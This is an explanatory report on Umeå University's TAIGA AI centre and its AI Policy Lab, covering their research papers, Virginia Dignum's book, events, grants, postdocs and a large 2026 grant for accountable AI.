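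This is a good reply to the charge that the method hides moral choices, since an ordinary hiring system contains the same choices where nobody can see them. It doesn't explain who should decide when the stakeholders still disagree. In the mortgage case, the paper suggests that customers who want more privacy might find another bank. People who apply for welfare or asylum can't go elsewhere, so in those cases the choice of norm needs the backing of a law or some other democratic decision. The paper's conclusion calls for legislation and standards, but mainly to enforce such methods and assign responsibility.

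The 2019 paper is now mainly of historical interest. It was a sketch that left a formal language for the requirements and working software to later research. The group's glass box project was scheduled to run until the end of 2024. The EU's AI Act of 2024 took a broadly similar approach, making it a legal duty to assess high-risk systems against set requirements.

The method is also harder to apply to newer AI systems such as chatbots. A mortgage system's decision and interest rate are easy to check, but a chatbot produces free text on any subject, and few norms about text can be turned into a simple test. Developers can use a second AI model to judge the chatbot's answers, but then the monitor is opaque too. The method still suits systems with narrow outputs, such as those that rank applicants or allocate benefits.

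### The AI Policy Lab

Umeå University (2024) announced the start of the AI Policy Lab on 18 January 2024, with Virginia Dignum as scientific director. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which also funds WASP, pays for part of it. The lab was to have a permanent research staff and offer short fellowships to Umeå researchers from different faculties. The university also promised expert advice on regulations and how to comply with them, as well as workshops, seminars and training for policymakers, researchers and the public.

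Petter Ericson, a computer scientist, and Titareva, who studies AI in education and policy, are staff scientists at the lab. Tucker, who works on AI in healthcare, divides his time between the lab and the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jason Tucker*. At the lab's open day in November 2025, visitors could bring their own AI problems to a drop-in clinic for practical guidance, according to Umeå University's *AI Policy Lab Day 2025* (2025).

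In November 2024 the lab held a summit in Stockholm with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The summit led to a ten-page agenda published in 2025, whose 30 authors include Virginia Dignum, Catherine Régis, Kerstin Bach and Frank Dignum. *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* argues that research should inform AI policy, and that "evidence" should include theory and fundamental rights as well as numbers.

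Virginia Dignum presented the roadmap at a UN-backed internet forum in June 2025. Its research priorities include governance across borders, ways to measure AI's benefits and risks, and the needs of particular sectors, according to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). She also wanted policymakers to start with "question zero", whether AI is the best option. That question is more useful than the roadmap's broad principles, such as human and planetary welfare, because it can lead to a decision not to use AI.

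Other speakers discussed how far AI rules should converge worldwide. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, thought that powerful interests would probably capture a single global authority. Anne Flanagan, a former EU policymaker, preferred rules that differ between regions but work together. Eltjo Poort of the IT consultancy CGI said that clear rules speed up innovation because companies know what is expected of them. He added that the AI Act focuses on companies that provide or deploy AI and partly overlooks consultancies like his, which work between the two.

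The lab and Mila also started a network of AI policy researchers, and the roadmap guides its work. The second day of a follow-up summit in the Netherlands in November 2025 was about moving beyond high-level principles, and Ericson helped lead a workshop at the summit, according to Mondai's *Global AI Policy Research Summit 2025* (2025).

### An anti-capitalist AI policy

*AI Policy for Whom?*, a paper from the lab by Ericson, Carli, Tucker and Virginia Dignum, argues that current AI policy, including the AI Act, serves corporate interests because it assumes that people are rational, self-sufficient individuals who can protect themselves. The four presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2025.

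Consent to data collection is their clearest example. European data protection law relies heavily on people agreeing to the use of their data, but few people can understand what they are agreeing to. Even well-informed individual consent can't prevent harm to people who never agreed. If enough people share their data, a company can build a profile of a whole group and use it against members who refused.

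Ericson and colleagues are also sceptical of fines, which they regard as a minor operating cost for large firms. They would rather have regulators suspend harmful systems, order companies to redesign them or exclude the companies from public contracts. They also want limits on lobbying, rights for workers to contest and halt harmful systems, and publicly owned computing power, data and AI laboratories. They argue that policymakers should be "explicitly and consciously sceptical, even antagonistic, towards capital and capitalism".

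The argument about consent is stronger than the one about fines, for which the paper gives no figures. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst violations. No firm would consider a fine that large minor, although regulators may never impose one. The authors also go too far in claiming that the Act has no framework for systemic risks, since it sets special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Many of their proposals don't depend on opposing capitalism. The authors describe them as common in other areas of public policy, and a supporter of free markets could also want less lobbying and stronger sanctions.

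The paper is in tension with the 2019 glass box method, which turns values into measurable requirements. Ericson and colleagues criticise a style of government that turns values into metrics and treats political problems as technical ones. Virginia Dignum co-wrote both papers. The two papers are compatible if a democratic process chooses the norms and engineers only check them, but the 2019 paper didn't require that.

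Wallenberg money also supported this paper, through WASP-HS. Virginia Dignum is a senior adviser on AI policy to the Wallenberg foundations, according to her Swedish staff page. That is a close relationship with a funder, but the paper is openly anti-capitalist, which is some evidence that the foundations don't dictate the lab's conclusions.

Five lab members apply similar ideas to current EU policy in a paper listed on the AI Policy Lab's page *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy*. They criticise the European Commission's "AI First" strategy for putting speed and competitiveness above democratic values and benefits to society, and propose "purpose first" instead.

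### *The AI Paradox*

Virginia Dignum made her case to general readers in *The AI Paradox*, which Princeton University Press published in February 2026. Each of its eight main chapters is about a paradox, with titles such as "The justice paradox" and "The power paradox", according to its library record. The paradox of the title is that the more AI can do, the more it reveals what is irreplaceable about human intelligence.

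In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a critical review in *The Nation*, Tarnoff (2026) describes Virginia Dignum's view that AI is good at analysing data and processing language but struggles with creativity, empathy, moral judgement and complex reasoning. She thinks expecting a machine to match the full range of human intelligence is as absurd as expecting better aeroplanes to lay eggs. Because she believes real superintelligence lies in human cooperation, she favours smaller, specialised systems that help people work. These would also weaken the large companies that alone can afford the biggest models.

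The book's political message is that people can choose AI's direction. Dignum repeated it in a Carnegie Council podcast in July 2026, complaining that people treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. She argued that because people build AI, they can build it differently or not at all. In the book, she compares regulation to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster safely.

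Ben Tarnoff, a technology writer, agrees with Dignum that AI needs demystifying but thinks she is too confident about what language models are. Researchers still disagree over whether these models only imitate patterns or can reason with concepts. Engineers can open up a car and see how it works, but even a language model's creators can't explain exactly why it gave a particular answer. People don't necessarily understand or control what they have made. Tarnoff would therefore restrict AI to certain areas of life rather than help the industry spread it everywhere with better safeguards.

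Tarnoff is right about the limits of the car comparison, and the book's list of things AI struggles with is out of date, since current models are good at complex reasoning. Dignum's political argument still holds, because a government can refuse to use a capable system just as it can refuse a poor one. Tarnoff's own proposal to contain AI also assumes that societies can choose where to use it. But deciding whether to deploy a system is different from controlling it afterwards, and the fact that people built it isn't enough to show that they can control it.

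He also thinks the book reflects a European faith that government, industry and civil society can reconcile their interests, and he doubts that technology giants will cooperate. This criticism doesn't apply to *AI Policy for Whom?*, in which Virginia Dignum and her colleagues had already argued that regulators must confront those companies.

### How the lab and TAIGA are connected

The lab is tied to TAIGA mostly through people and events. Virginia Dignum chaired the panel on the future of work at TAIGA's opening in 2022, before the lab existed. Ericson and Carli were scheduled to present *AI Policy for Whom?* in the session on power and democracy at the TAIGA Days in November 2025. TAIGA lists Tucker among the people in its focus area on critical, ethical, legal and social AI, according to Umeå University's *Critical ethical legal and social AI*.

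The two units also planned a joint film screening on 19 November 2025 to end the lab's open day and begin the TAIGA Days. The film, *Humans in the Loop*, is about Nehma, an Adivasi (indigenous) woman in India who labels data to train AI systems. They planned to follow it with a discussion of the role such workers play in the AI industry.

The directors also work together. Besides the roadmap, Frank Dignum co-wrote the lab's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, on how to set up an international scientific panel on AI. He and Virginia Dignum are married, which makes informal cooperation easy but means the link between the units depends partly on two people.

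Neither unit appears to be formally part of the other. The lab belongs to the Department of Computing Science, whereas TAIGA has only its administration there. Unlike TAIGA, the lab has its own research staff. It advises governments and international bodies on AI policy, and a public authority would go to it for help complying with the AI Act. TAIGA covers many more subjects and has money to give to researchers at all the faculties, so a surgeon or an artist at Umeå would go there to find a partner and seed money for an AI project.

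## Events, grants and funded research

TAIGA's most regular event is #frAIday, a series of Friday lunchtime talks about AI. Each talk lasts 45 minutes, and people can attend on campus or over Zoom. Most speakers are researchers from Umeå and elsewhere, and some are artists, lawyers or people from companies. Recordings of some talks are online.

The series is older than the centre. Umeå University's list of past talks begins in the spring of 2021, when many speakers came from the Department of Computing Science. Andrea Aler Tubella, for example, spoke about contesting algorithmic decisions, and Maarten Jensen about prototypes for social simulation. The speakers in later terms were more varied. Elmira van der Broek of the Stockholm School of Economics presented an ethnographic study of fairness in AI hiring, and the art lawyer Alana Kushnir discussed how existing law affects AI-assisted art.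 Frank Dignum gave practical advice in a talk called "What do you buy when you buy an AI system?"

The talk on 4 December 2026 was about modelling epidemics of Covid-19 and Bundibugyo, a type of Ebola, and how context and culture shape people's understanding of outbreaks, according to Umeå University. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died, so nursing and burial customs matter much more than they did for Covid-19. A model that works for one disease in one country may therefore leave out the behaviour that matters most for another disease or in another country.

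Several talks in spring 2026 dealt with what AI researchers take from the communities they study. In February, Frank Dignum argued that most people who say AI could help indigenous communities really use those communities' problems to showcase an AI application, according to Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2026). He wanted researchers to develop AI with the communities instead. A March talk, which Umeå University announced as "AI as an extractive practice", compared AI with other practices that extract something of value.

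In April the speakers described a more concrete test, in which they tried to translate a traditional herding practice of the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, into formal logic and looked for the points where the translation failed. They used social practice theory, which explains behaviour through shared routines. According to Umeå University, the logic could represent the herders' roles and routines but not other parts of the practice. One case study can't establish how far this problem extends, but the problem is directly relevant to socially aware AI, which depends on putting norms and conventions into a form that a computer can use.

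Other talks are more like training sessions. In June, Alexandra Kafka Larsson, who runs the company Parsd, was due to demonstrate ways to use AI in academic work without relying on invented sources, according to WASP's *#frAIday*.

### The TAIGA Days of November 2025

The TAIGA Days are the centre's yearly event. In 2025 the organisers used them to plan the four new themes instead of presenting the year's research. According to Umeå University, they wanted each session to produce a list of interested people and concrete action points for the following months. Attendance was free, and participants didn't need to know how to solve problems with AI.

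After a film screening with the AI Policy Lab on the evening of 19 November, the first full day began with talks on power and democracy. Simon Lindgren, a professor of sociology at Umeå, was to speak on why critical theory matters for AI. The second keynote speaker, Molly Wright Steenson, studies the history of AI and design and heads the American Swedish Institute in Minneapolis. Her subjects included AI "bubbles" and "winters", periods when enthusiasm for AI runs too high or collapses. In one of the shorter talks, Amanda Musco Eklund, a doctoral student in law, asked whether legality will survive automated border control.

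Frank Dignum and Keith Larson, an ecologist who directs the university's Arctic Centre, opened the afternoon session on the Arctic. Researchers from across the university could then propose ideas for joint work.

The regional session on 21 November had two speakers from outside the university's research staff. Fredrik Lekander works for Norra Skog, an association of forest owners in northern Sweden, where his job includes giving staff generative AI tools and automating their work. Erik Vallgren is chief data officer at Region Västerbotten, the regional authority, and works on AI agents for healthcare. He is also a doctoral student in informatics at Umeå. They spoke about existing uses of AI. The discussion afterwards was meant to identify what companies, healthcare and public bodies need, which gave outsiders a chance to influence research questions before any project existed.

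In the afternoon, Ola Lindberg, a professor of education, spoke about what happens when schools and universities have no clear strategy for AI. Participants then worked in groups to find gaps in what students, teachers and professionals learn about AI. The event ended with an "AI jam" at UmArts, the university's art research unit, where people could try live coding and build musical instruments.

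### Theme meetings in 2026

Two of the themes each had a two-and-a-half-hour meeting in April 2026. Loïs Vanhée led the one on power and democracy on 17 April, a guided discussion in which participants described their work and what they would need to start new research together. Umeå University's *AI and power & democracy* (2026) defined the subject very broadly, to include disinformation, AI regulation, gender studies, management and the use of AI to analyse political speeches.

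A broad definition brings in more people but makes a shared research question harder to find. The April meeting was also supposed to give participants an overview of who was interested in the theme. The TAIGA Days session five months earlier had been meant to produce such a list, so work on the theme seems to have moved slowly. But new people may have joined in between, and the university called the April meeting the theme's first.

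The Arctic group had already met in February and was further along. On 24 April, Frank Dignum led an open meeting on AI, the Arctic and social responsibility. The topics included helping Arctic communities understand AI and take part in decisions about it. According to Umeå University's *TAIGA theme meeting on AI, the Arctic, and social responsibility* (2026), work with indigenous peoples and local communities should start from questions that both sides formulate together. This would address the objection Dignum raised in his February talk. The organisers also hoped to prepare funding applications and new university courses.

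### Students for Students

S4S, short for "Students for Students", is a student-led group within TAIGA that organises AI activities and connects students from different subjects. It grew out of TAIGA's March 2025 invitation to students to arrange events for each other. Its first event was a session at the TAIGA Days that November, open to bachelor's, master's and doctoral students. It ran at the same time as the regional session, where students could meet local employers, so they had to choose between the two.

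A year later S4S was teaching other students about who decides what AI systems do and who is accountable for them. The centre's calendar for 25 November 2026 also listed the last of four sessions of an AI policy literacy course, on how people can use their knowledge to influence AI's future. The course and S4S's teaching are probably connected, because they share a subject and appeared within days of each other. According to Umeå University, the calendar listed a two-day workshop for doctoral students, starting on 30 November, with Vaasa and Åbo Akademi in Finland.

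### Microprojects

TAIGA's smallest research grants are for microprojects, short pieces of research by Umeå staff and doctoral students. In February 2024 two focus areas opened calls, one on critical, ethical, legal and social AI and the other on understanding and explaining AI. Each had SEK 100,000 to give, including overheads, and could divide it among several projects, so applicants had to state both the budget they wanted and the minimum they needed.

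TAIGA's micro-project funding could pay for research time, equipment, travel or guest speakers. According to Umeå University's *Two Calls for Micro-Project Funding at TAIGA* (2024), the coordinators would judge applications on their fit with the focus area, scientific interest, feasibility and transdisciplinarity. The first call also gave priority to projects likely to produce tangible results. Both calls encouraged collaboration between disciplines but didn't require it. Researchers had less than three weeks to apply, and the winners had to spend the money in 2024 and report by the end of January 2025.

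These are very small sums. With overheads, SEK 100,000 probably covers little more than a month of a postdoc's time, so it suits a pilot study or workshop better than a full research project.

The winners and their results are hard to trace. Umeå University's AI news list, *More news*, goes back to February 2025, just after the reports were due, and has no item about the projects. Even a one-page summary of each project would help later applicants see what they could achieve with the money.

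An earlier call, from the Social AI focus area, also offered SEK 100,000. TAIGA asked for projects that would build the university's capacity in research, teaching or outreach. It preferred them to start in autumn 2023, although the application deadline was 15 November.

The same focus area used to give grants of SEK 25,000 to researchers who lacked the time to write an application for a larger project. According to TAIGA, the application had to be new and include at least two Umeå partners from different disciplines. The scheme was a sensible use of a small budget, because a sum too small to fund much research can still pay for the time needed to apply for a much larger grant.

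### The four postdocs

TAIGA's four postdocs are a much larger commitment. Each is in a different department, and the centre designed the posts to connect two of its focus areas.

| Postdoc | Department or school | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Burcin Genis-Ergün | Psychology | How people experience presence and interact with machines in virtual and mixed environments |
| Dorna Behdadi | Historical, Philosophical and Religious Studies | Moral agency and responsibility between people and AI |
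| Michel Rouleau-Dick | Law | Sovereignty and legal status under pressure from AI and climate change |
| Niclas Hell | Business, Economics and Statistics | Education policy, governance and how institutions change |

Behdadi asks when, if ever, it is appropriate to feel guilt, resentment or gratitude towards an AI system, which is partly a question about responsibility. Resentment normally makes sense only towards someone who could have known better and can answer for what they did. If a chatbot doesn't meet those conditions, a person who resents its bad medical advice should direct the complaint at the company that built or deployed it. Behdadi also studies the ethics of giving machines human voices and other social cues, which may encourage people to blame or thank the machine.

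According to Umeå University's *Postdocs at TAIGA*, all four postdocs do "truly interdisciplinary AI research", though this is clearer for some than for others. Hell's post connects AI management with AI in health and medicine, but the university describes his current work as a study of how people in the United Kingdom discuss the recovery of education policy after Covid-19. That description mentions neither AI nor medicine. The study may help explain how organisations learn from a crisis, but its link to the post's two focus areas isn't obvious.

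Rouleau-Dick's post is the best example of what TAIGA intended. He works in the Department of Law and the Umeå School of Architecture, with support from TAIGA, according to UmArts' *Michel Rouleau-Dick*. His post is titled "AI and spatial analysis", and UmArts' *Postdoctoral Research* adds that it concerns the Arctic. He is also part of an UmArts project on how art, design and architecture can contribute to debates about AI.

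His research is about how sovereignty and legal status might take new forms as AI spreads and the climate changes. International law traditionally expects a state to have a territory, a permanent population and a government that can deal with other states. If the sea covers a low-lying island state's territory and its people move abroad, lawyers have to decide whether the state still exists and whether it keeps the fishing rights in the waters around it.

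At the TAIGA Days, Rouleau-Dick gave a talk on "AI-mediated international law", which concerns a different way AI can affect international law. If many foreign ministries used the same few language models to interpret treaties, the companies that train those models could influence how states understand their obligations, although no state had agreed to give them that role.

He has also been a fellow of the Arctic Six, an alliance of northern universities, working on Arctic sovereignty from the perspectives of international law and AI, according to Umeå University's *Artificial intelligence*. Architecture is relevant because claims to land and sea depend on maps. An AI model can track retreating ice or a moving coastline in satellite images, but a lawyer has to determine whether the change has legal effect. A post in a single department would probably cover only one of these tasks.

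### Three doctoral positions

In late 2025 TAIGA announced three doctoral positions with other departments. The informatics position, on AI in the public sector, had a deadline of 19 December. The other two, in computer science and educational science, had yet to be advertised, according to Umeå University.

Sharing the positions follows the part-funding model of the 2021 strategy and makes them safer. A Swedish doctorate takes at least four years of full-time study, so students who started in 2026 would finish around 2030, after both TAIGA's current mandate and the university's AI investment have ended. They will need their departments' support even if the university closes the centre.

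### SEK 40 million for accountable AI

On 2 December 2026, TAIGA announced a grant of SEK 40 million for research on accountable AI, by far the largest sum connected with the centre. Only 10 of 161 applications, about 6 per cent, were successful. On its front page, TAIGA credits the winning application to its collaboration with the AI Policy Lab.

Umeå University reported the next day that the grant will fund a new centre to study how AI influences decisions in healthcare, education and public administration. The grant is five times the university's annual budget for university-wide AI and 400 times that of a microproject call.

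In all three fields, accountability can be unclear because a person usually makes the final decision but may rely on an AI system's advice. Suppose a system recommends sending a patient home, the doctor agrees and the patient gets worse. The doctor can say the system seemed reliable, the hospital can say the doctor had the final word, and the developer can say its product only gives advice. Each has a reasonable defence, and the patient may find that nobody is accountable.

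Researchers have to know how much the advice changes what people do before they can assign responsibility fairly. If doctors check each recommendation against their own examination, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the result. If they have thirty seconds per patient and almost always agree with the system, their approval is a formality, and the hospital that set up the work that way should be held responsible. The glass box method doesn't measure this effect because it checks the AI system, not what a doctor or official does with the output. Studies of people at work would fill that gap.

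The three fields also differ in how people can challenge a decision, which makes them worth comparing. A patient can often get a second opinion, and a student can ask a teacher to reconsider a grade, but someone refused a public benefit usually has to make a formal appeal.

### What TAIGA only lists as news

TAIGA's front page also carries news about projects that the centre doesn't appear to fund or run. Much of its news column repeats the university's general AI news, such as an item on a tool that predicts what unknown bacterial proteins do. The "Recent activity" section is more confusing because it puts TAIGA's own postdocs beside work from elsewhere in the university.

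ASCLEPIUS, the EU healthcare project, appears in both places. The announcements name Umeå University as the participant and mention no role for TAIGA. The €20 million is the budget for the whole project, so Umeå's share is presumably much smaller. The project fits the centre's focus area on health and medicine, and people associated with TAIGA may well work on it, but that isn't enough to count it as one of the centre's own.

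"AI, Power and Politics" is a research cluster that studies how AI affects democracy, including political communication, decision-making in institutions and relations between countries. Umeå University hosts it, Lindgren leads it, and WASP-HS funds it from 2025 to 2030, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *AI, power and politics*. Eva Erman, a political scientist, leads the institute's part. There is no evidence that TAIGA funds or leads the cluster, although it is easy to confuse with TAIGA's theme on power and democracy. The two are linked through Lindgren, who gave a keynote talk at the TAIGA Days and has spoken at #frAIday.

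TAIGA has a documented but smaller part in a WASP-HS project led by Sarah Cook, a guest professor. Two postdocs in art and AI, Daniel Shanken and Yong Suk Lee, joined the university through the project in January 2024. UmArts names TAIGA as a project partner, together with Bildmuseet, the university's museum of contemporary art. Shanken later gave a #frAIday talk on making art amid the rise of generative AI. TAIGA can fairly claim to have supported this work, but the two aren't among its own four postdocs.
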